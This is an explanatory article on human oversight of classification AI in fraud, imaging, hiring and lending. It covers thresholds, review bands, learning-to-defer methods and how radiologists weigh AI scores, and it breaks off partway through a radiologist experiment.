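# Human oversight of classification AI in fraud detection, medical imaging, hiring and underwriting

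## How a classifier sorts cases, and where people can step in

Classification AI, or a classifier, is software that assigns cases to categories or ranks them. Banks use it to flag suspicious card payments, hospitals to flag high-risk mammograms (X-rays of the breast), recruiters to rank job applicants by fit, and lenders to separate borrowers who will probably repay from those who will probably default. A classifier can be built from a simple statistical formula or a large neural network.

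Human oversight is the work people do to catch and correct a classifier's mistakes. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, defines it more fully as having at least one person who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It also warns that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. Much depends on which cases reach that person, which depends partly on arithmetic.

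### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each case a score, a number that often estimates the probability that the case is positive, meaning that the payment is fraudulent, the patient has cancer or the borrower will default. The organisation using the classifier picks a threshold, the score at which it starts to handle cases differently. For example, payments below the threshold might go straight through, while those at or above it wait for an analyst.

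A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a negative case that the classifier flags, such as an honest payment that the bank blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a positive case that it does not flag. Sensitivity is the share of all positive cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of all negative cases that it does not flag. The false positive rate is the share of all negative cases that it flags, so a specificity of 99% means a false positive rate of 1%.

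Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this with data on 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The score was the blood level of a protein divided by the volume of the prostate, but the arithmetic is the same for AI. At a threshold of 0.08, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, leaving a specificity of 16%. At a threshold of 0.15, specificity rose to 57% and sensitivity fell to 72%. Only the threshold changed, so a claim that a classifier "catches 98% of cases" means little without the threshold and the specificity at that threshold. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

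Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, known in medicine as positive predictive value. It is the most tangible measure for the reviewer, the person who examines a case and can change its outcome. In the prostate example, precision was 26% at the 0.08 threshold, since 489 of the 1,889 flagged men had significant cancer.

A classifier can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated. Scores are well calibrated if they match how often cases turn out to be positive, so that, for example, about 20% of the cases with a score of 20% are positive. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model gives a random malignant case a higher score than a random benign one 91% of the time. Dividing all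 its probabilities by 100 would not change that figure, because the cases would stay in the same order. But even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

### Why most alerts can be false

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on it directly. As *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains, calculating sensitivity takes only the positive cases and calculating specificity takes only the negative ones, so a change in nothing but the mix leaves both where they were. (Real populations tend to differ in more than the mix, and Monaghan and colleagues accept that both measures can then drift.) Precision combines the two groups, so it depends on the base rate:

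precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 card payments are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. A classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 800 of the frauds and misses 200. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. That makes 10,790 alerts, of which 7.4% are fraud. If each alert takes six minutes to review, analysts need 1,079 hours in total and spend 999 of those hours on honest payments.

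Suppose 600 of 100,000 mammograms show cancer, a base rate of 0.6%. With the same 80% sensitivity and a specificity of 98.5%, the classifier flags 480 mammograms that show cancer and 1,491 that don't. Of these 1,971 flagged mammograms, 24% show cancer.

The second classifier is slightly worse than the first, with a false positive rate of 1.5% against 1%. It looks about three times as good only because the base rate is higher in the population it sorts. If only 0.1% of cases were positive, its precision would drop to about 5%. A bank that wanted half of its alerts to be real fraud, without missing any more fraud, would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

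The misses are harder to find. In the payments example, 200 frauds are among the 989,210 unflagged payments, roughly one in 5,000. Reviewers who work only on alerts will never see them, however careful they are.

### Flagging, ranking and sorting

Organisations use scores in three ways. They can flag the cases that need attention and leave the rest alone. They can rank cases so that somebody can start at the top. They can also use the score to sort cases into outcomes, such as approval or refusal.

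In fraud detection, the classifier mainly flags payments for an analyst to check or the bank to block. In medical imaging, it flags suspicious scans, and some hospitals also use it to rank scans so that a radiologist reads the most urgent first. In hiring, it ranks applicants. In underwriting, the assessment of applications for loans or insurance, it sorts applications into approvals, refusals and often a middle group for a human underwriter.

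Each job depends on a different property of the score. Ranking needs only the right order, so it can work with poorly calibrated scores. A lender that refuses everyone above a 10% predicted risk of default, or sets its prices by predicted risk, needs those predictions to match actual default rates. Flagging needs calibrated scores if the threshold is stated as a probability, but a fraud team can also set its threshold by trial, at whatever score yields a manageable number of alerts.

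The jobs also overlap. A recruiter who has time for only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applicants creates a threshold at place 50, though nobody chose a cutoff score, and the ranking in effect rejects the other 950.

### Where a person can act

A person can step in at four points. The first is before every decision, as when a doctor must confirm each diagnosis. The second is also before the decision, but only for selected cases. When the system sends a case to a person instead of settling it automatically, engineers call this deferral, and the range of scores that triggers it is the review band. Third, a person can monitor totals, such as the number of alerts per day or the refusal rate for each group of applicants, and change the threshold when those totals look wrong. Fourth, a person can hear an appeal from somebody who objects to the outcome.

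These positions are usually described by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", but the terms are used inconsistently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields that used it differently. In aviation the person was there to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses for further training. Official definitions also differ. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as two names for one supervisory role. An EU expert group, whose wording *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, extends "on the loop" to include intervention while the system is being designed, and adds "in command" for control over the system's activity as a whole. A company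 that promises regulators a human on the loop could therefore mean either that someone can veto the system's decisions while it is running or that someone has a say in its design.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no outcome follows, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the system's output takes effect anyway, the person is a switch and is on the loop. Suppose one bank releases a suspect payment only when an analyst approves it, and another releases it after ten minutes unless an analyst objects. The two analysts may see identical screens, but if they are too busy to respond, customers at the first bank have to wait for their payments, while the second bank releases payments even if they are fraudulent.

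Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat "over the loop" as a separate position and name a typical failure for each of the three positions, based on their reading of earlier research. Combining this with the test of doing nothing gives usable definitions.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
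|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Decides or approves each case | No outcome follows | Approval becomes a rubber stamp when volume is high |
| On the loop | Watches live and can stop or change an outcome | The system's output takes effect | Attention fades, or alerts overwhelm it |
| Over the loop | Sets thresholds and limits, reviews totals | The system carries on with its current settings | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

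One system can contain all three kinds of oversight, so the label applies to a particular decision and is a poor description of a whole product. Darapaneni and colleagues classify fraud alerts as "on the loop", which suits payments as a whole, since most need nobody's approval. But when the bank holds a payment until an analyst releases it, that analyst is in the loop. For the 989,210 payments that raised no alert, a person can at most be over the loop.

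Suade, whose software prepares regulatory data for financial institutions, takes a human-over-the-loop approach. According to PDPC, Suade normally tunes its model to favour false positives over false negatives. Its research found that some users preferred the reverse, so people now adjust the balance to suit the user. Computer Weekly reported that the Singaporean bank DBS also chose an over-the-loop approach for its anti-money-laundering model.

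PDPC suggests choosing between positions by first considering how likely and how severe the harm would be, then whether anyone can reverse it and whether a person can take part at all. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody can approve each trade. EDPS (2026), a checklist on human intervention, also recommends matching the effort to the risk. Both are advice from regulators, and neither includes a test of whether the recommended position works.

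Baum and Laux go further and argue that only the corrective role is oversight. They say that someone who must click "approve" before anything can happen is a component of the process, and loses some of the distance needed to judge it. This holds for the system as a whole, because a reviewer who sees only flagged cases is badly placed to notice that the threshold is wrong. It is less convincing for individual cases, since a radiologist who rejects a wrong flag has surely corrected the system. Baum and Laux accept that the person in the loop is sometimes the only plausible overseer, and they propose adding someone independent at a higher level to look at patterns across cases.

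### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine purposes lawmakers may have for requiring human involvement, and observe that lawmakers rarely say which they want. Some of these purposes, such as slowing a system down, preserving jobs or proving that something has been done, have little to do with good decisions. Four purposes matter most in fraud, imaging, hiring and lending, and they call for placing the person at different points in the process.

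To catch errors, a person needs to review selected cases before the decisions take effect. Crootof and colleagues describe what happened without this review in Michigan, where the state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those where a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still a very high error rate. Reviewing cases one at a time also misses some errors. For example, a recruiter can't tell that a classifier scores women lower on average without comparing scores across many applications.

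A person whose role is to add information has to review each case before the decision is made. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct it. The score doesn't show that this patient is different, so a rule that sends only uncertain scores to a person would miss the case. The reviewer also needs information that the classifier lacks, so someone who sees only the score and the data behind it has no new facts to add.

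Crootof and colleagues hold that a person can fairly answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. A physician who makes the final diagnosis may meet that standard. An analyst with six minutes per alert cannot answer for 200 frauds that never triggered an alert. Responsibility for those unseen cases belongs over the loop, with whoever chose the alert threshold and could have changed it. Organisations do not always assign it there, and people with no real control can end up taking the blame. The legal literature calls this role a "liability sponge".

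The affected person should be heard on appeal, by someone who can give reasons and reverse the outcome. To appeal, people must also know there is a decision to challenge, and EDPS points out that they may not be aware that an automated system has judged them. Michigan sent questionnaires to people it suspected, but many went to mailboxes that the recipients did not check. When they did not answer, the agency began to take the money.

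## Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviews cost money and reviewers make mistakes. A case should therefore go to a person only if the errors a reviewer is likely to prevent would cost more than the review plus the errors the reviewer is likely to add. An organisation that can roughly price the review and both kinds of error can calculate its review band, the range of cases it should send to a person.

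### The threshold without a reviewer

Suppose a bank can only pass or block each payment. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FN the cost of a missed fraud and C_FP the cost of blocking an honest payment. Passing the payment has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

In an invented example, a missed fraud costs the bank 500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs 10. The bank should block a payment when its risk of fraud is above 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%, even if the payment is almost 98% likely to be honest. At a 2% risk there are 49 honest payments for each fraud, and blocking all 49 costs 490, which is less than the 500 lost by missing the fraud.

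The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies. In *FiFAR*, a synthetic dataset of bank account applications, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) allowed the classifier to flag 5% of honest applications, which put the threshold at a score of 0.051. That threshold is right only if missing a fraud costs about 19 times as much as refusing an honest applicant. Anyone who oversees a threshold can do the same calculation and ask whether they would defend the ratio.

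### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the bank can also send a payment to an analyst. Each review costs 3, the price of six minutes' work at 30 an hour. The analyst misses 15% of frauds and refuses 3% of honest payments. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses the same error rates for cases in which a criminal has taken over the customer's account, but these are assumptions and nobody measured them. The expected cost of a review is then

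3 + (0.15 × 500 × p) + (0.03 × 10 × (1 − p)) = 3.3 + 74.7p

The bank should defer when this is lower than the cost of the better automatic decision.

| Probability of fraud | Cost of passing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 9.95 | 3.67 | Pass |
| 2% | 10.00 | 9.80 | 4.79 | Review |
| 5% | 25.00 | 9.50 | 7.04 | Review |
| 10% | 50.00 | 9.00 | 10.77 | Block |
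| 50% | 250.00 | 5.00 | 40.65 | Block |

Review is cheaper than passing when p is above 0.8% and cheaper than blocking when p is below 7.9%, so the review band runs from 0.8% to 7.9%.

The idea of a band goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave the optimal rule for when a classifier should "reject" a case, meaning decline to classify it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the rule as rejecting a case when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. If every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection a loss of c, a classifier with two categories rejects when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the band runs from 20% to 80%. If c is more than 0.5, guessing has a lower expected loss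 than rejecting, so there is no band.

Chow's band is centred on 50% because both kinds of error count equally. In the payments example, a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a wrong block, which moves the band down to around 2%.

Chow's fixed cost of rejection also leaves out how often the person will be wrong. If the bank used a fixed cost of 3 and assumed that its analysts never made mistakes, its band would run from 0.6% to 70%. Allowing for their mistakes hardly changes the bottom of the band but lowers the top to 7.9%. At a 50% risk, for example, blocking costs 5, while a review costs 40.65, nearly all of it from frauds that the analyst would let through.

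So in this example the most suspicious payments need no reviewer. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues describe a different set-up as usual, in which the classifier sends its highest-scoring cases to analysts and accepts the rest. In the earlier payments example, 7.4% of the 10,790 alerts were fraud. With the costs used here, reviewing all of them would cost 8.84 per alert and blocking all of them 9.26, so the analysts would save only 0.42 per alert. The bank would do better to block alerts with a fraud probability above 7.9% and review the others.

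Reviews become more expensive when staff are scarce, because an analyst who takes one case has to leave another. If that raises the effective price of a review from 3 to 6, the band narrows to between 1.5% and 4.4%. Just above a price of 8 it disappears, and the bank should make every decision automatically. In its calculations, the bank can raise the price until the number of payments in the band matches the number its team can review. (Queues with deadlines complicate this, as the section on fraud detection explains.)

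### When the most suspicious cases do need a person

Two changes would raise the top of the band. The first is a higher cost for false positives. If wrongly blocking a payment costs 200, perhaps because the payment is a house deposit, review is worthwhile between 2.1% and 71%. In the applications that *FiFAR* imitates, a false positive can leave someone without a bank account or access to credit, so a cost as low as 10 would be hard to justify there.

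The second change is a more skilful reviewer. If the analyst misses only 1% of frauds and the other original figures stay the same, the top of the band rises from 7.9% to 46%. With a perfect analyst, it reaches 70%. Above 70%, wrong blocks are too rare to justify spending 3 per payment to prevent them. With a perfect analyst and a cost of 200 per wrong block, the top would rise to 98.5%.

Some products already leave only the suspicious cases to people. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes software that closes reported emails it judges harmless and leaves the rest to security analysts. Participants in the trial learned that its "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. Reviewing emails that are 80% likely to be malicious makes sense if treating a genuine email as an attack does serious harm. But if those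 figures hold in use, about one in 20 of the emails the software closes without review is malicious.

### Learning to defer

The band is calculated as if analysts were equally good at every kind of case, which is unlikely. *PixSim* assumes that analysts refuse 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which a criminal tricks the customer into authorising the payment, because the payment then comes from the real customer on their usual device. For these scams, the band in the payments example would shrink to between 1.2% and 2.9%. The bank should therefore send a payment with a 5% risk to an analyst if it suspects an account takeover, but block the payment if it suspects a scam.

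Learning to defer is a family of methods for deciding which cases go to a person. They estimate how likely the classifier and each available person are to be right about a case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed the approach in 2018, objecting that rejection rules ignored how well the person who receives the case performs.

If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the optimal rule is simple. The classifier decides when it is more likely to be correct than every available person. Otherwise, the case goes to the person who is most likely to be correct. With unequal costs, the system compares expected costs instead. For person j, with a miss rate m_j and a false positive rate f_j on cases like this one, the cost is

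review cost + (m_j × C_FN × p) + (f_j × C_FP × (1 − p))

This is the earlier formula with error rates that vary by person and by case.

Without workload limits, the optimal rule would send every case to one analyst if that analyst were better than everyone else at everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, a system that takes these limits into account. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

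DeCCaF starts with a classifier that estimates the probability that each alert is fraud. A second model learns from the analysts' past decisions and estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. It covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. Earlier methods for teams generally needed every analyst's decision on every case, which few organisations can arrange. In training, both models give more weight to cases where an error would cost more.

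Finally, a solver takes a batch of alerts, such as one day's work, and assigns each to the classifier or to one analyst. It looks for the best set of assignments that keeps everyone within their workload limit. It assigns the batch as a whole because a system that took alerts one at a time could fill the best analyst's day with cases that a colleague would have judged almost as well.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. They created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. In each, nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared the alerts about equally. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. The paper does not name the baseline for that figure, but the results by scenario are consistent with it being "one-vs-all", an earlier method that models each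 analyst separately. DeCCaF was clearly better than one-vs-all in five scenarios, and the sixth was inconclusive.

This is weak evidence that the system would help a real fraud team. The researchers simulated the analysts' decisions with formulas, set so that an average analyst would incur a lower total penalty for errors than refusing every flagged application would. They therefore assumed that human review was useful. In the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false positives, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right, and in one of these DeCCaF did no better than assigning alerts at random.

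The test also left out an obvious alternative, a simple review band. In *FiFAR*, the year before, much the same team had compared such a band with two methods that modelled each of 50 simulated analysts. The band refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they had no time left, and accepted the rest. With mixed teams of analysts, it had the lowest error score in every scenario. On a scale where each missed fraud counts as 1, the classifier alone scored 918, the band 746 to 768, and the more elaborate methods 765 to 790. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts were good at catching them. Modelling the analysts did help when the whole team behaved in simpler ways, for example by relying heavily on the classifier's score.

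Routing by skill can also be unfair to staff. An analyst who is good at hard cases will get more of them, so their error rate will look worse than their colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply fresh data on how analysts decide.

### Tests with real people

Later tests have used real human judgments, though not those of fraud analysts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used people's labels for small photographs, sorted the labels into three groups that each stood in for one expert, and added noise. Learned routing was more accurate than a rule that used the classifier when it was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random. That rule was easy to beat because it ignored which experts were good at labeling which photographs.

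Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that existing methods need a lot of data labelled by every expert and costly retraining when the team changes. Their alternative narrows each case to a few plausible answers and picks the expert who is best at telling those apart. In tests on photographs and skin images, it needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert and kept its accuracy when data were scarce.

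The most informative experiment, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), directly tested how to divide work between people and AI. Members of the US public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and were paid more for accurate answers. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

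In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate. When that estimate was between 33% and 69%, people were more accurate than the AI. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI was no better than chance. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. The range is roughly centred on 50%, much like Chow's, because the experiment treated both kinds of error as equally bad.

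In the second stage, new participants worked under several policies, including the one predicted to be best based on the first stage. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI alone for comparison.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
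| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Automating the cases where the AI was confident improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people the AI's estimate for every statement, and cut human work by more than half. Showing people the estimate on the remaining cases made almost no further difference.

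Automation improved accuracy in the experiment because participants gave the AI's estimate too little weight, mainly out of overconfidence in their own judgment. If they had combined their own knowledge with the estimate perfectly, they would never have done worse than the AI, and automation would have gained nothing. The experiment counted only accuracy, so costs can't explain the result. The payments example gives a separate reason to automate confident cases, since reviews cost money. A fraud team with overconfident analysts would have both reasons to automate.

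The case for involving people also depends on how good the AI is. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. They ran no new trial and assumed that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy still sent people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. Even that gain is uncertain, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 were on statements with a wrong or ambiguous official answer.

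These participants were members of the public judging neutral facts, and professionals may know more things that the AI doesn't. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) used professional judgments: recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays by 159 radiologists, from an earlier experiment that the next section describes. For each X-ray and each of two diagnoses, the paper's system chose between the AI's estimate, a radiologist's reading without AI, and a radiologist's reading with AI. It based the choice on the image, the diagnosis and the AI's estimate. The score was 1 for a perfect probability and 0 for a completely wrong one, minus a penalty whenever a radiologist took part.

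The researchers trained the system on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65. The table shows how often it involved a radiologist as the charge rose.

| Charge for involving a radiologist | Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) | Cardiomediastinal abnormality (in or around the heart) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 54% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.02 for using a radiologist, the system still sent about half of the X-rays to one for airspace opacity, but only one of the 65 for the other diagnosis. A hospital that set a single review rate for the whole AI product would therefore review too many or too few X-rays for at least one of these diagnoses. Choosing case by case improved the score over the best single choice for all cases by 0.025 with no penalty, 0.028 with a penalty of 0.02 and 0.010 with a penalty of 0.05. At penalties of 0.10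 and above, there was no gain because the AI alone was the best choice for every case.

These gains are small and come from only 65 test images. The system also selected among readings that radiologists had already made, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had received only the cases it chose for them. The score penalized a missed abnormality no more than a false alarm of the same size, which few hospitals would accept. A heavier penalty for misses could lead the system to send radiologists many of the cases it left to the AI.

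### When the scores are wrong

All of these rules depend on how accurate the estimated probabilities are. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each category, which worked better on a set of remote-sensing images. An organisation can also recalibrate its scores by checking how often past cases at each score were positive, but this works only while new cases resemble the old ones.

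Fraud changes constantly. If the fraud rate doubles and nothing else changes, a payment that the classifier still scores at 0.7% has a true risk of about 1.4%. The bank in the example would pass that payment at an expected cost of 7, although a review would cost 4.35. The bank needs to move its review band, but it can't tell that from the scores alone.

Deferral can make the change harder to notice, because a system may receive human feedback only on the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation with feedback that also arrives late. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes letting the classifier decide alone within a range of scores only while random audits support doing so. The audited cases must be old enough for their true outcomes to be known. Without that evidence, analysts decide those cases.

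The reviewers' error rates can also change, sometimes because of the deferral rule itself. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives the example of an airport screener who receives only bags that the scanner has wrongly flagged for harmless pointed objects. The screener may learn to let pointed objects through, including the rare dangerous one. This is a hypothesis, but if it is correct, it would undermine any band based on error rates measured on a more balanced set of cases. Staff turnover and fatigue could have similar effects. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour and availability, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about the problem of changing experts.

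Confident errors are the hardest to fix, because they can occur even when the scores are well calibrated. Suppose 10,000 payments each have a score of 0.5%, and 50 of them are fraudulent, as predicted. All 50 could be among just 200 payments that fit the pattern of a new scheme. The true risk within that group is 25%, so the bank should block all 200, but it passes them because they have the same score as the other 9,800 payments, which are honest. Slightly widening the band of scores sent for review would still miss them. A random audit of 200 of the 10,000 payments would find only one fraud on average, which is consistent with the 0.5% score. To find the scheme, someone has to notice what the fraudulent payments have in common that the classifier has missed.

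## How reviewers use the system's output

A reviewer's error rates depend on what the reviewer sees, although the review band is set as if they were fixed. Most reviewers see the classifier's score or flag before they decide. A score can help a reviewer avoid a mistake, but it can also lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine evidence. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a case is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. A reviewer starts with the odds implied by the base rate and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. That ratio is how often the evidence appears in positive cases divided by how often it appears in negative ones.

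Suppose 10% of patients sent for a chest X-ray have a certain disease, which means odds of 1 to 9. One X-ray shows a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. That patient's odds of having the disease are now 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

A reviewer who followed this rule perfectly would do at least as well, on average, with the AI's score as without it, because they would change a decision only when the combined evidence justified it and would ignore a worthless score. The score might still mislead them in a particular case. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use this benchmark to split the effect of assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge and the loss from using it badly. Assistance does harm when the loss exceeds the value. People can use a score badly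 in at least three ways.

### Too much weight

Automation bias means giving the system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of commission, or to overlook a problem the system did not flag, which it calls an error of omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

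Those figures compare good advice with bad advice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, also includes readings without advice. Without AI, radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the version of the experiment. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, their false positive rate rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%.

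Such results show that wrong output can do serious damage, but they don't prove that people trust AI too much. Someone who gives a reliable system the weight it deserves will still accept some of its mistakes. To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to compare the weight people give the output with the weight its accuracy justifies.

### Too little weight

The people who judged Wikipedia statements in the experiment described earlier made the opposite error, automation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found the same error in a dataset of 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two chatbots. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the chatbots only about a quarter of the weight implied by Bayes' rule. Those who worked with the stronger chatbot, GPT-4o,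 were less accurate than GPT-4o alone.

Neglect alone, where a reviewer gives a score too little weight, reduces the score's benefit but does not make it harmful. The reviewer adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough, so they miss some good changes to their decisions but make no bad ones that a perfect reasoner would have avoided.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The third error can make a useful score harmful. In the X-ray example, the radiologist has reached 40% because of the shadow. The AI analyses the same X-ray and also reports 40%. If its score comes entirely from the shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the score as an independent opinion multiplies the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, which is a probability of 80%.

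If the AI had missed the shadow and detected a separate sign of equal strength, the correct estimate would have been 80%. The screen shows 40% in both situations, so the radiologist can't tell from the score how far to adjust their own estimate.

Double-counting can even move a reviewer's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 40%, the base rate is 10%, and the AI's score is 20%. If the radiologist treats the score as independent evidence, the estimate rises to 60%, because the score is above the base rate. But if the score already reflects the shadow and everything else the radiologist noticed, something reassuring in the image must have lowered it, and the radiologist should go down to 20%.

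Automation neglect can partly offset this error. If the AI reports 40% and the radiologist gives its evidence a quarter of the normal weight, they multiply the odds by the fourth root of six, about 1.57. They end at 51%, much closer to the correct 40% than the 80% they would reach at full weight. Kong and colleagues therefore warn against simply encouraging people to trust AI more. In their model, a more capable AI can make a person less accurate when most of its evidence overlaps with the person's own, because the person then has more evidence to count twice.

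### The radiologist experiment

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists use AI predictions. Most participants worked through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. They read chest X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients.

The experiment had four conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray in all of them, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

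One group of 159 radiologists read different cases in each condition. The 33 in Vietnam read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would forget the earlier reading. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers measure how a radiologist's estimate for the same case changed after seeing the AI's prediction.

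The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image. The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists, who read every case along with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The researchers used a panel because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

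The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of its predictions and a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so using both could have improved accuracy.

Radiologists did not achieve that gain. They paid attention to the AI, since seeing its prediction brought their estimates 18.3% closer to it, but their average error, measured as the distance from the panel's answer, did not improve significantly. Access to clinical history reduced that error by 4.0%.

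The average is flat because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and made their assessments worse when it was uncertain. The model that best fits the radiologists' behaviour gives their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, where 1 would be correct for both. In this model, they also treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although perfect reasoners would have lowered them, which is the mistake in the X-ray example.

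The researchers sorted the repeated readings by how double-counting would change each estimate, then measured how the radiologists' error changed. That error averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the whole experiment.

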